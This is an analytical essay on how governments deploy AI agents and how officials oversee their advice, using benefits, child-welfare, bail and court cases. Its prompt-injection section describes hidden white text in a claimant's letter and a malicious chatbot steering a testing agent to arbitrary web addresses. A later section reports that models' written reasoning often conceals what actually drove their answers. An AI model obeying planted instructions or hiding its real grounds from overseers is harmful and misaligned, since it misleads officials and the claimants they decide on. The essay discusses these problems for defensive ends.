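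An agency can make the guidance binding on itself by writing it into staff rules and supplier contracts. It can also build the limits into its software. If the payments database rejects the agent's credential, the agent can't make a payment, whether or not the guidance is binding.

### Agents that governments already use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made agents available to all its employees in December 2025. The FDA said staff could choose whether to use them for work such as inspections, reviewing products before they go on sale, and monitoring them afterward. The agents run in a secure government cloud, and the models do not train on the data that staff enter or companies submit. According to Tobacco Reporter's *FDA Deploys Agentic AI to Assist Regulatory Reviews*, a spokesperson called the tool "exploratory" and said the agents do not make regulatory decisions.

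The agency later let staff build custom agents in Elsa, its internal AI tool, and began connecting Elsa to a new platform that combines more than 40 data sources. Staff had previously uploaded documents to each chat, which was tedious but limited what the software could read. Jeremy Walsh, the chief AI officer, said, "Now, Elsa sits on top of our data." The wider access could make analysis much better, but it also makes each agent's permissions more important.

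Neither FDA announcement specifies which records an agent can change or who has to approve the change. The agency says its experts verify all inputs, analytic processes and uses of the output. That would be a lot of checking, and the announcements give no figures on how thoroughly staff do it. The main figure they give is that more than 70% of staff had voluntarily used Elsa by December 2025, which is evidence that the tool is popular but not that it is accurate.

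More evidence may take time. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reported in July that changes in senior leadership had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. Following an executive order, the FDA (2026) now calls AI "Super Intelligence", so searches for later results will need to include that term.

Singapore has given a fuller account of what its agents are permitted to do. GovTech, the agency that builds its digital government services, introduced two AI coding agents in October 2025 and a third in April 2026. IMDA reports that GovTech first restricted them to its own employees and to non-critical systems that held less data. It also blocked connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to other software. During this phase, GovTech began building central logging and a list of approved connections.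 It is now extending the agents to other government agencies, with contractors to follow.

This gradual expansion is sensible, although central logging from the start would have been safer. The published lessons are mostly about making the agents easier to use. Developers had trouble with network settings, for example, and had to approve too many commands. GovTech responded by letting them run agents in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer where some commands need no approval. IMDA's account contains no figures for errors or security incidents.

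In a 2025 tender notice, *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion*, Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) sought suppliers to help develop and pilot an AI agent for the public in the government's app. The department chose Anthropic, an American AI company, and the assistant will start by helping people find work and training. According to HTN's *DSIT partners with Anthropic on AI assistant to help people navigate GOV.UK*, it will remember earlier conversations so that people can continue where they left off. No results from the pilot appear to be public yet. Before the assistant submits anything for a user, the department should publish what the assistant may send, what it stores and how the user can cancel an action.

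### Harm that permissions do not prevent

A document can contain instructions meant for the agent, an attack called prompt injection. Someone might use white text in a medical letter to tell the agent that the patient meets every condition for the benefit. An official reading the letter would not see the text, but the agent might treat it as an instruction.

The Google and Singapore tests demonstrated this danger. Researchers used an agent to test other chatbots for safety, and set up a malicious chatbot that put harmful instructions in its replies. The agent sometimes followed them and visited arbitrary web addresses. A list of permitted websites would have limited the damage. The disability agent has no web tool, so it couldn't have visited those addresses, but it could still write a misleading draft. The Canadian government advises departments to treat outside text as data to analyse and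 never as instructions, but a language model receives both as text and may confuse them. The benefits agency could compare the text visible on each page with the text the agent received, which would expose white lettering but not an instruction printed in ordinary type on page 240.

Too many approval requests can also weaken the controls. If the disability agent needed three approvals per claim, officials would receive 120,000 requests a year, or 480 every working day. At one minute each, these would take 2,000 hours, which is more than a full-time official works in a year, and reviewing the evidence would take additional time. People who keep receiving harmless requests are likely to start approving them without reading them.

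Jennifer Franks of the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, told MeriTalk that an agent's autonomy should depend on the consequences of its actions. She does not expect people to approve every one. The software company Dayos, another of IMDA's case studies, applied a similar idea by scoring each type of internal IT request for the harm a mistake would cause, whether staff could undo it and whether human review was realistic. Its agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%. A benefits agency could, on the same basis, let its agent add a removable label to a file without prior approval, but few of the agent's other actions are as harmless as a password reset.

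Permissions do the least to limit an agent's influence as an adviser. The Canadian government warns that busy employees may start to treat recommendations or rankings as decisions, even when the software can only make suggestions. In the experiment with 500 closed files, the agent's draft determined the official's answer in about three in ten. If those had been live claims, the payment program would have carried out every decision, because each would have had a valid approval.

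## Making the official's review of the analysis real

In the invented benefits agency, the payment program carries out whatever an official approves, so the official's 20-minute review is the last chance to catch a bad draft before it affects a claimant. Researchers have tested similar reviews with judges, social workers, bank staff and civil servants, and people corrected bad advice in only some of the tests. Most tests used a score or a one-line recommendation, which is much easier to take in than an AI agent's written draft.

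### Accepting too much, too little or the wrong advice

The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. People can also use advice selectively, following it when it fits a stereotype or something they already wanted to do. Selective use is hard to spot because the overall rate of agreement with the advice can look reasonable.

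Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for automation bias and selective use in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023. They gave people a prediction of a teacher's performance and other evidence that contradicted it. They told some people that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Neither the 605 people in the first experiment nor the 904 in the second deferred more to the algorithm than to the expert. But people in the second experiment were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

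Alon-Barkat and Busuioc then repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants, who showed neither automation bias nor selective use. They did so shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results, and they suggested that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect may fade, and an agency should not rely on one reassuring test of its staff.

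A study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, got a less reassuring result from private-sector staff. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan, chose one from each pair, and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well in an earlier task. About a third decided without AI ratings. Another third saw ratings from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw ratings from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

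The warning did not prevent it. People who decided alone tended to favour women, while those with the generic model favoured men. The fair model removed the gender gap but not the nationality bias. Yet people followed neither model closely. Even when the ratings clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the model. They lost most of the benefit of the advice but were still influenced by its bias. A benefits agency therefore can't treat frequent disagreement with its agent as proof that officials are thinking independently.

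In its summary of the research, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they wanted guidance on when to override the advice and feedback on whether their decisions were right. Officials who review benefit claims rarely get such feedback unless a claimant appeals, and people who wrongly receive an award have no reason to appeal.

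### A judge with risk scores

Researchers tested algorithmic advice to judges in Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a promise to return to court or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, and a formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first report on the trial, described it as the first randomised trial of how such scores affect judges' decisions in real cases.

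Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The judge saw the recommendation in about half of them, chosen at random. Scoring the decisions was difficult because nobody can know whether a person who had to post bail would have missed court if released without it. But because the cases were assigned at random, both groups should contain about the same share of people who would miss court if released. If more people in one group are released and then miss court, the judge has failed to identify more such people in that group. The researchers could therefore measure the difference in errors between the groups without knowing the total number of errors in either.

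The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in about 76% when the judge had, but seeing it did not reduce the judge's mistakes. The recommendations were often harsher than the judge's decisions, and following them every time would have produced worse decisions, mostly by requiring bail from people who would have caused no trouble. A large language model deciding alone also did worse than the judge, though a model from 2024 is a poor guide to current ones. The data were incomplete, and the researchers presented these results as an illustration of their method.

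In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed studies of risk assessment in criminal justice and similarly concluded that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. This finding is somewhat reassuring for anyone who fears that judges simply obey a score, but it is less relevant to the disability agent, whose draft gives the official a finished argument as well as a result.

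### Allegheny County's screening tool

Child welfare provides better evidence on whether staff correct a faulty tool. Allegheny County began using its 1-to-20 risk score in August 2016. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect to the county's hotline, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. The worker has the caller's account and can look up hundreds of details about the family in the county's records. Two statistical models use those records to estimate each child's chance of being taken into care and of being reported again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the case.

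The county's tool marks a call as a "mandatory" investigation if a child's score for being taken into care is 18 or more. The worker can still close the case, but only with a supervisor's approval. Workers don't need approval to investigate a family with a low score.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017 in which workers had a real choice. The overall share they investigated stayed at about 45% after the launch, probably because the county investigates as many cases as its resources allow. But workers shifted toward the highest-risk reports, investigating 71% of them, up from 58%.

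For part of this period, the tool showed some wrong scores because faulty database queries returned zeros for details that were in the records, such as parts of a family's history with child welfare. Most displayed scores were still close to the correct ones, which the researchers later recalculated. The fault created an experiment that nobody could have run deliberately, because it would have put children at risk.

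Workers often made the right choice anyway. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then found that the county should provide services in more than half of the underrated cases, compared with 15% of the others. When the tool wrongly marked a report as mandatory, workers and their supervisors closed the case 43% of the time. They were less successful with other scores that were too high.

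These results do not show that workers noticed the fault. They had heard from the caller, could see the correct records and knew how to do the job without a score, so they may have given the score little weight when other evidence was strong. That would have protected children just as well. De-Arteaga and colleagues were unsure whether new staff who had never worked without the tool would do the same. The disability agent could leave its agency with similarly inexperienced staff within a few years, as officials who used to read whole files leave and the agency trains their replacements on drafts.

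Evidence on race is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the share of reports investigated fell slightly for Black children after the launch and rose slightly for white children. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) cites two other evaluations, from 2019 and 2024, in which racial disparities in child protection narrowed when staff had an algorithm's support, although the effect on children's welfare was less clear. But in 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University estimated that if Allegheny's tool had decided alone, the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated would have been 20 percentage points, which workers' decisions reduced to 9.

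The Associated Press reported this research in 2022, along with critics' fears that the tool could harden racial disparities. County officials called the research hypothetical and said that social workers could always override the tool. The tool had indeed never decided alone. But this defence relies on workers to correct a disparity in the scores, and the county's own rule makes it harder for them to disagree with the highest ones.

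Another criticism is that the models are trained on records from public services that poor families use more than rich ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers did not investigate high-scoring families more often in poor neighbourhoods than elsewhere. This doesn't answer the criticism, because poverty may already have raised those families' scores.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills tested a similar tool in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. The trial covered 4,681 children. The teams that decided whether to investigate could see a score from 1 to 20, but only for randomly chosen families. A team of about five workers first heard the new allegation, then looked up the score and talked until everyone agreed. Using the score was voluntary, but the teams' notes show that they used it in at least 73% of cases.

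Children whose families had a score available later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. That result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, though the result for a combined measure of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment narrowly meets it. The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or high-scoring families more often. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from searching through a family's history, so they could concentrate on what had changed.

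The trial provides weaker evidence about fairness. Without the score, teams investigated low-risk Black children far more often than other low-risk children, and with it the gap largely disappeared. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. Differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink, but not by a statistically significant amount. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant combined result, which the researchers later traced to an error in how they used their statistical software.

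Grimon and Mills also estimated that workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone. They had to model this because no family's case was decided by the score alone.

The Colorado workers always knew something important that the model's score did not reflect, because the new allegation was not an input to the model. The benefits officials lack this advantage because the disability agent reads the entire file they work from. The agency could restore some independence by having the official phone the claimant before opening the draft. A ten-minute call on each of the 12,000 or so claims that depend on difficult judgements about work would take 2,000 hours a year.

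### Whether oversight rules can do harm

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, doubts that any rule requiring human oversight offers reliable protection. Green (2021) examined 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Some restrict decisions made entirely by software, others require that people keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" oversight but don't define it.

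Green argues that people are generally bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London judged about three times as many facial recognition matches correct as really were. American judges, by contrast, often override recommendations to release people, and they are often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations are a usual remedy, but they can make people trust a wrong recommendation more, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check.

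If so, the rules may reassure legislators and the public that a flawed system is safe, so an agency can adopt one that it would otherwise have to fix or reject. They may also shift blame from the leaders who chose the system to the front-line employee who approved its output, making that employee a moral crumple zone.

Green's example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use a risk score in sentencing, provided it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. The US Office of Personnel Management's hiring memo has a similar problem, because it expects officials to be able to reach the same result from the source documents. An agency can reasonably want its agent to change officials' minds by pointing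 them to evidence they had missed. Officials then have to open that evidence and weigh it.

The Allegheny and Colorado findings count against the broadest version of Green's argument, because staff in both places used a score without obeying it. Green knew of the Allegheny study but thought the rest of the evidence outweighed it. The Colorado trial came later and is stronger evidence because it measured harm to children as well as agreement with a score. The judge in Dane County also did better than the recommendations alone would have. These results support keeping people in such decisions, at least where they have information the software lacks.

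Rather than removing them, Green proposes that an agency justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and not start until the public has reviewed and approved the case. The Colorado trial is a good example of such evidence, but few agencies have anything like it, and the Home Office's asylum pilot was too small to qualify. Green is therefore more convincing about where the burden of proof should lie than about what people can do.

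### When there are not enough reviewers

An agency may accept that review works and still lack the resources to do it. Rudolf Rojas, the US Agriculture Department security lead who called a human in the loop "untenable" in October 2026, said "we just don't have the resources anymore". According to Will, Rojas wanted AI tools to do the work and report back to staff. He would allow this only in an agency that had a very good risk management framework, had analysed its networks and kept a buffer zone between its internal systems and the internet.

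Rojas's conditions suit IT, which he was talking about. If an agent wrongly blocks a computer from the network, a technician can restore the connection. But none of the conditions would catch a draft in which the agent misread a surgeon's letter, because an agent with minimal privileges can still give bad advice. Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection, who disagreed with Rojas at the same conference, compared using AI to giving a child a gun and said, "you are still responsible for the consequences."

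Rojas's point about resources applies to benefits too. If an agency has too few officials to review its agent's drafts properly, keeping their signatures on the decisions makes the process look safer than it is. The agency would do better to use the agent on fewer claims, or for simpler work such as listing the documents in a file. If the law allows automated awards, the agency could also have officials review only the refusals. If half of the 40,000 recommendations are refusals, officials could spend 40 minutes on each instead of 20 without working longer. Nobody would check the awards before payment, so the agency would have to accept some wrongful ones.

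### What twenty minutes a claim achieves

The 13,333 hours of review a year would fill the working time of about eight officials, but officials also spend some of their time on training and meetings. If each has 1,500 hours left for claims, the agency needs nine officials.

If officials caught 60% of the agent's wrong recommendations, as in the experiment with 500 closed files, they would correct 1,200 of the 2,000 it makes each year and miss the other 800.

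That calculation leaves out the mistakes officials add. In the same experiment, they rejected 25 of the 250 unaltered recommendations, or 10%. At that rate, officials would reject the recommendations on 4,000 claims a year. Only 1,200 of those rejections would correct an error, and the other 2,800 would replace a right answer with a wrong one. The total would be 3,600 wrong outcomes, compared with 2,000 if officials had approved every draft unread.

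The sample was small, so the true rejection rate could be lower. But even at about 6%, the bottom of the margin of error, the review would add roughly as many errors as it corrected. A review that corrects 1,200 errors reduces total errors only if officials wrongly overturn fewer than 1,200 (about 3%) of the 38,000 correct recommendations.

These figures are invented, but any real agency could have the same problem. This agency would score well under guidance that treats frequent overrides as a sign of healthy review. But it needs to know how many overrides were right and whether they moved claims towards award or refusal, since a wrongful refusal usually does more harm than a wrongful award.

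### Ways to arrange the review

An agency can choose when officials see the draft, what they see with it and who checks their work. The table shows the extra work that five designs might require in the invented agency, assuming each full-time official provides 1,500 hours.

| Design | How the agency uses it | Extra hours a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the draft | 40 more minutes on 12,000 difficult claims | 8,000 | 5.3 |
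| Showing evidence against the recommendation | 5 more minutes on every claim | 3,333 | 2.2 |
| Second reviewer | 40 minutes on the 4,000 claims where the official rejects the draft | 2,667 | 1.8 |
| Random sample | 3 hours on each of 400 claims where the official accepts the draft | 1,200 | 0.8 |
| Planted errors | 20 minutes on each of 500 test files | 167 | 0.1 |

An official who forms a view before seeing the draft can compare the two, instead of reading the file to confirm what the draft concluded. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested this approach and two others that forced people to think before taking AI advice, in an experiment with 199 people. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, although people liked the most effective ones least. The Colorado teams also heard the allegation before seeing the score, but Grimon and Mills did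 not test whether the order mattered. The main drawback is the time officials need to read much of the file themselves, so the table limits this design to the difficult claims.

Showing officials the evidence against a recommendation might make them more critical than explaining why it is right, but the closest research results are discouraging. In the study by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals saw a plus or minus rating for each of an applicant's characteristics, and a biased model still swayed them. An agent also can't list evidence from a letter it failed to read. A simple program could help by listing the pages that the draft doesn't cite and the pages from which the software extracted very little text.

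Evidence from Colorado gives some support for adding second reviewers, since the score improved equity more in larger teams there. A second review of every claim would take another nine officials. If they caught 60% of the 800 remaining errors, 320 would be left, but two people reading the same draft may well miss the same letter. The second reviewer should therefore start from the file, without seeing the draft or the first official's answer. Reviewing only the rejected drafts would take much less staff time and could prevent many of the 2,800 wrong overrides, but it would catch none of the 800 errors that officials accepted. It would also give busy officials a reason to agree with the agent, because agreeing avoids a second review.

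Reviewing a random sample of accepted drafts reduces that incentive. Specialists who read 400 of these files in full would expect to find about nine wrong outcomes. They could correct only those nine, but they could estimate that between about 1% and 4% of all accepted drafts were wrong. They could also give officials the feedback that the bank and human resources staff wanted. This case for sampling rests on statistics, and none of these trials tested whether sampling improves later decisions.

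An agency can measure whether officials are paying attention by planting errors in the drafts they review. It takes closed files, changes the names, adds a known fault to each draft and mixes the files with live claims. Airport security services similarly insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans. Allegheny's faulty scores accidentally tested workers in this way, and revealed more about their judgement than an agreement rate could have. The planted faults need to resemble the agent's real ones, such as a missing hospital letter, and approving a test file must not start a payment.

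With 500 planted errors a year, the agency could estimate the office's overall catch rate to within about four percentage points. Each of the nine officials would see only about 55, so the margin for an individual's catch rate would be about 13 points, too wide to rank staff fairly. The agency should tell officials that it plants errors and uses the results to improve the review.

Using all five designs would take more time than the original review. The agency could start with planted errors, random samples and second reviews of rejected drafts, which would need fewer than three extra staff. If officials still missed many errors in the difficult claims, the agency could have them judge those claims before seeing the draft, or stop the agent from recommending an outcome for those claims.

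## Giving reasons that people and courts can test

When an official in the invented benefits agency refuses a claim, the agency has to tell the claimant why. The refusal letter may be the only part of the process the claimant sees, so it has to explain enough for them to decide whether to appeal and what to argue. A tribunal can use the same reasons to check whether the refusal was lawful.

In *South Bucks District Council v Porter* (2004), an English planning case, Lord Brown wrote that reasons could be brief if a reader could understand them and see how the decision-maker had settled the main points in dispute. The US Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that officials who stop someone's welfare payments must state their reasons and indicate the evidence they relied on. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), US courts have also judged an agency's decision on the grounds the agency gave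 at the time, so its lawyers can't defend the decision with new reasons later.

Having to write reasons can also improve the decision. An official who must explain why a surgeon's letter didn't count may reread the letter and change the result. The law professor Bridget Dooling warns that "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking" (quoted in Ascher, 2026, *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*).

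### When an explanation is not the real ground

The disability agent can write a persuasive case for either result, as the experiment with 500 closed files required it to do. A convincing draft is therefore weak evidence of why the agent made its recommendation.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed how far a model's explanation can differ from the cause of its answer. In one test, they gave language models sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always A, and the models then chose A more often on new questions. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer, and one model's accuracy fell by 36 percentage points across 13 tasks. The models' explanations gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern or the suggestion. In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran a similar test on models that write out their reasoning before answering.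 They added hints to the questions, and when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned doing so only 25% of the time. Both experiments used models that are now old.

Newer models have not removed the problem. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called reading a model's written reasoning a promising but imperfect and possibly fragile way to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what the written reasoning shows. Better initial training improved the first ability, and later training could increase the second. The researchers regard both as imperfect measures, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they improve.

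The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found similar trends when it tested models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. For example, newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues write in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some of these changes came faster than they had expected.

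These researchers mainly want to catch agents that do something harmful, but their findings also matter for explaining a benefits recommendation. If a model can reach an answer without writing down any steps, the steps it does write may not be the ones that produced the answer. None of this research shows how often the reasons stated in a draft about a disability claim would differ from the actual grounds.

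The benefits agency could estimate that by changing the stated reason and running the agent again. It might take 200 closed files in which the agent recommended refusal and named one decisive fact, such as the claimant's ability to sit for two hours. Testers would change every mention of that fact in each file, for example from two hours to 20 minutes. If the agent still recommended refusal in 50 of the files, the fact it called decisive did not decide the recommendation in a quarter of the sample. Some of those 50 claimants may deserve refusal on other grounds, but the draft should have given those grounds.

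Even with a good result, the official still has to open the evidence, and can adopt the agent's argument as the agency's reason only after checking it and finding it persuasive.

### Challenging a secret score

Three court cases show how much people can find out about a score that counted against them. All three involved statistical scoring systems, which are simpler than an AI agent. In each case, the company behind the score treated its method as a trade secret.

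The first case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-scoring company, had automatically assessed her as too great a financial risk. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions, and an Austrian court found that the company had not provided it. When the customer tried to enforce that finding, another court asked the EU Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

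The EU court ruled in February 2025 that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer could understand which of her personal data it had used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. The company might instead tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. To withhold anything as a trade secret, it had to show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which would weigh the company's interest against hers.

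Eric Loomis got much less in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin sentencing case that Green criticised. COMPAS, a commercial tool, had rated him at high risk of reoffending, and its developer, Northpointe, would not reveal how the tool weighted the factors. The state's Supreme Court held that the process was fair, partly because Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score.

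The Wisconsin court ordered that future reports containing COMPAS scores carry written warnings, including that the weights were secret, that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population and that some studies had raised questions about its treatment of minority offenders. These warnings give judges reasons to doubt a score but no way to tell whether it is wrong. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court itself had struggled to learn how COMPAS worked.

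Teachers in Houston had more success in 2017. Their school district rated them with software from SAS, which estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers rated ineffective. It had no access to SAS's source code and did not check the scores. It also told teachers that it would not correct an individual score, because that meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district and might change everyone else's results.

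When the district asked a federal court to dismiss the teachers' case, Judge Stephen Smith dismissed most of their claims but let them argue at trial that the district had denied them a fair process, because they had no meaningful way to show that a score was wrong. Even their expert, who had seen far more of the code than any teacher could, had failed to reproduce the scores. The judge reasoned that if a public body's secret method is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to strike down the policy, and he did not order SAS to publish its secrets. The district settled before trial and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

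The two American cases differ mainly in how much the score counted. The Wisconsin court thought that the score had not changed the sentence, while a Houston teacher could lose their job over a low score. *Loomis* is therefore a poor precedent for an agency where officials' answers depend on the agent's draft in three files out of ten. The Austrian customer had the easiest case because EU legislation already gave her a right to an explanation, so she did not have to derive one from a general guarantee of fairness. A claimant at an EU benefits agency would have the same right only if the agent's draft counted as an automated decision, as the SCHUFA credit score did.

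The Houston expert's failure also suggests that publishing an agent's code would do little for claimants. They need to know which evidence counted against them and what different evidence would have changed the result. The agency can find out what would have changed the result by altering a fact and running the file again, which is the same kind of test that checks the agent's stated reasons.

### The Dutch nitrogen model

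People also need to be able to challenge the analysis behind permits, where a single model can affect thousands of decisions. The Netherlands has many small nature reserves close to farms and roads. Ammonia from manure and nitrogen oxides from engines settle on the reserves and help grasses crowd out rarer plants. Under EU law, an authority may approve a project only if it is certain the project will not damage a protected site.

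In 2015, the Dutch government introduced a national programme to manage this, built around software called AERIUS. An applicant entered the details of a planned cattle shed, for example, and AERIUS calculated how much nitrogen would fall on each hectare of nearby reserves. The government expected other measures to reduce total nitrogen, and it allocated part of that expected reduction to new projects. A project that added no more than 0.05 moles per hectare a year, or about 0.7 grams of nitrogen, needed no permission. Many projects that added up to one mole needed only a notification, and those that added more needed a permit.

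Environmental groups challenged permits for livestock farms in the province of Noord-Brabant. To show that a calculation was wrong, they needed to know the assumptions behind it, including those about existing emissions, the weather and future economic growth. The province defended the permits it had issued, but it had not made most of the choices behind them, because national ministries were responsible for the model used for the calculations.

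The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled on the case in May 2017. It warned that AERIUS could be a "black box" to people who wanted to contest a permit, which would put them at a disadvantage against the authorities. The responsible ministers therefore had to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the model in full, in time and on their own initiative, so that people could have the model checked and a court could test decisions that relied on it. In 2018, the Dutch Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to automated property valuations for tax.

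The programme collapsed for another reason. After referring questions to the EU Court of Justice, the Council of State ruled in May 2019 that authorities could not grant permits by counting on future reductions that were still uncertain. That decision held up thousands of farm, housing and road projects. AERIUS stayed in use, and in 2020 a government-appointed expert committee concluded that its calculations were not suitable for permits because they were more detailed than the science could support. Objectors can challenge a cut-off in such calculations only if they know about it. In 2021, the Council of State found that a minister had not properly justified ignoring nitrogen more than five kilometres from a planned motorway.

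Publication did not make AERIUS accurate, and few farmers or residents could have checked it themselves. Publication mainly helps groups that have experts, whose findings can then benefit everyone else. The Dutch duty would also need adapting for the disability agent, because an agent can recommend different results on the same file, while entering the same farm into the same version of AERIUS should give the same answer. The benefits agency should publish the agent's instructions, the model it uses, the pass mark, the known faults and the test results for each group of claimants, including how often the recommendation changes between runs.

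### How American courts review models

US courts apply a similar duty to the models behind federal rules. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets a court strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court said in *State Farm* (1983) that this includes a rule for which the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicted its own evidence. Judges generally defer to an agency's scientific predictions and don't try to rebuild its models. But in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that an agency must explain a model's assumptions and methods, and defend them fully if someone challenges them.

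Agencies have lost court cases for using unsuitable models and for disclosing their methods too late. In 1994, a federal appeals court rejected the EPA's use of a general air-pollution model for an industrial chemical because the model bore no rational relationship to the chemical's known behaviour. In 2007, the same court threw out parts of a rule that let lorry drivers spend 11 hours at the wheel instead of 10. The transport regulator had relied on a model of crash risk but revealed its method too late for the public to comment on it.

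Individual benefit claims can sometimes be decided on evidence whose underlying data is not disclosed. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), an expert told a disability hearing how many jobs a former construction worker could still do, but would not hand over the private surveys behind the numbers. The Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this did not automatically make the evidence inadequate. The ruling is a weak precedent for an American agency that might want to rely on an AI agent's undisclosed workings, because the claimant's side could question the expert at the hearing, while an AI agent questioned about its draft may simply produce another plausible explanation.

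### One-line reasons from ChatGPT

A court has now examined decisions that officials justified with a chatbot. In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. In her judgment in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) recounts that staff at the endowment had already rated grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox, from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting unit, then went through those they had not linked to DEI.

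Fox pasted short descriptions of these grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", requiring an answer of fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term and did not read the grant applications. ChatGPT labelled a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes as DEI. Its explanation only summarised the project and added "#DEI". It also flagged a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, on the grounds that the writings would give insight into Jewish thought.

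The government argued that the exchange with ChatGPT had only provided context. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) reports that the court rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, which made the classifications "the Government's own". McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The case makes it harder for an agency to adopt a model's reasons and then disown them in court. It does not establish that an AI-written reason is unlawful in itself, because the grounds for the ruling would also have applied to a human reviewer.

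### The dispute over AI in federal rulemaking

Some US agencies want to use AI to write rules, which affect far more people than a single grant or claim. Undark (2026) reported that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. A department official said that drafting a rule should take no more than 20 minutes and that it could go from idea to White House review in 30 days. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether public comments support a proposal, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*.

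Speakers at a July 2026 panel disagreed about how much AI changes rulemaking, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. Cary Coglianese pointed out that agencies have long used software to sort comments, and that contractors once did the job with photocopies and scissors. Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, feared that nobody could show a court how a more advanced system had reached its conclusions. Jonathan Walter, of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, worried that officials could tell an AI system to ignore comments that mention race or gender. A left-leaning coalition sponsored the panel, so supporters of faster deregulation were not well represented.

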